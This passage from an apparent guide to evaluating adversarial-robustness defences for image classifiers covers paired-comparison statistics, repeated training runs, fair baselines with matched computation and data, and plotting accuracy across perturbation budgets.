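Suppose an addition gains 300 images and loses 174 out of 10,000. The gain is 1.26 points with a standard error of about 0.22 points, so the 95% interval is about 0.8 to 1.7 points. If the evaluator had tested the two models on separate sets of 10,000 images, with accuracies near 50%, the standard error would be about 0.71 points and the same gain would be within the margin of error.

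With 1,000 images and similar proportions, the addition might gain 30 images and lose 17. The net gain would be 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.68, so the interval would just include zero. Evaluators should therefore publish b and c, or the result for each image, along with the two accuracies.

SODEF's 1.7-point loss, a net 17 images out of 1,000, illustrates why. If the outcome changed for more than about 75 images in total, counting both gains and losses, that loss is within the 95% margin of error. Without those counts, the safest conclusion is that SODEF didn't help.

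These calculations cover only the variation from the choice of test images. Training the same model twice can also give different results, so a claim about a pretraining or training method needs several runs of each version. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against hidden triggers planted in a model, recommends reporting the average and standard deviation over repeated runs. More images or runs can't correct for a weak attack, which changed SODEF's result by 8.7 points.

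### Making the comparison fair

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) identifies mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computation as sources of bias in robustness tests. Its benchmark, AttackBench, runs gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks the available implementations, which helps an evaluator choose a reliable one.

If a defence takes 100 times as long per prediction, each attack step also takes at least 100 times as long, so evaluators are tempted to use fewer steps. Using the same number of steps for both models isn't always enough, because an attack on the complete defence may need more. It is better to run each attack until accuracy stops falling. A slow defence should also be compared with a baseline that uses the same computation per prediction, such as a larger network or an ensemble.

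The baseline should also get the same data. If a pretraining method uses 500,000 unlabelled images, the comparison model could train on those images with pseudo-labels. Otherwise, the result combines the effects of the method and the extra images. *SoK* also recommends giving every defence the same tuning effort, or using default settings for all.

Errors on clean images can distort comparisons of attack success, so *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests transfer attacks only on images that every model classifies correctly before the attack. This is sensible for comparing how well perturbations transfer, but it hides any drop in a defence's clean accuracy, so the gain in robust accuracy should still be measured on the full test set.

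An addition may help at a budget of 2/255 and hurt at 8/255, so the evaluator should plot accuracy for both models, starting at a budget of zero and increasing it until both accuracies reach zero. Tests in other norms are necessary only if the developers claim general robustness or the intended attacker could use other perturbations. For claims of general robustness, Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing with rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and increasing amounts of random noise. The developers shouldn't train on these changes first, because the test would then no longer measure robustness to unfamiliar changes.
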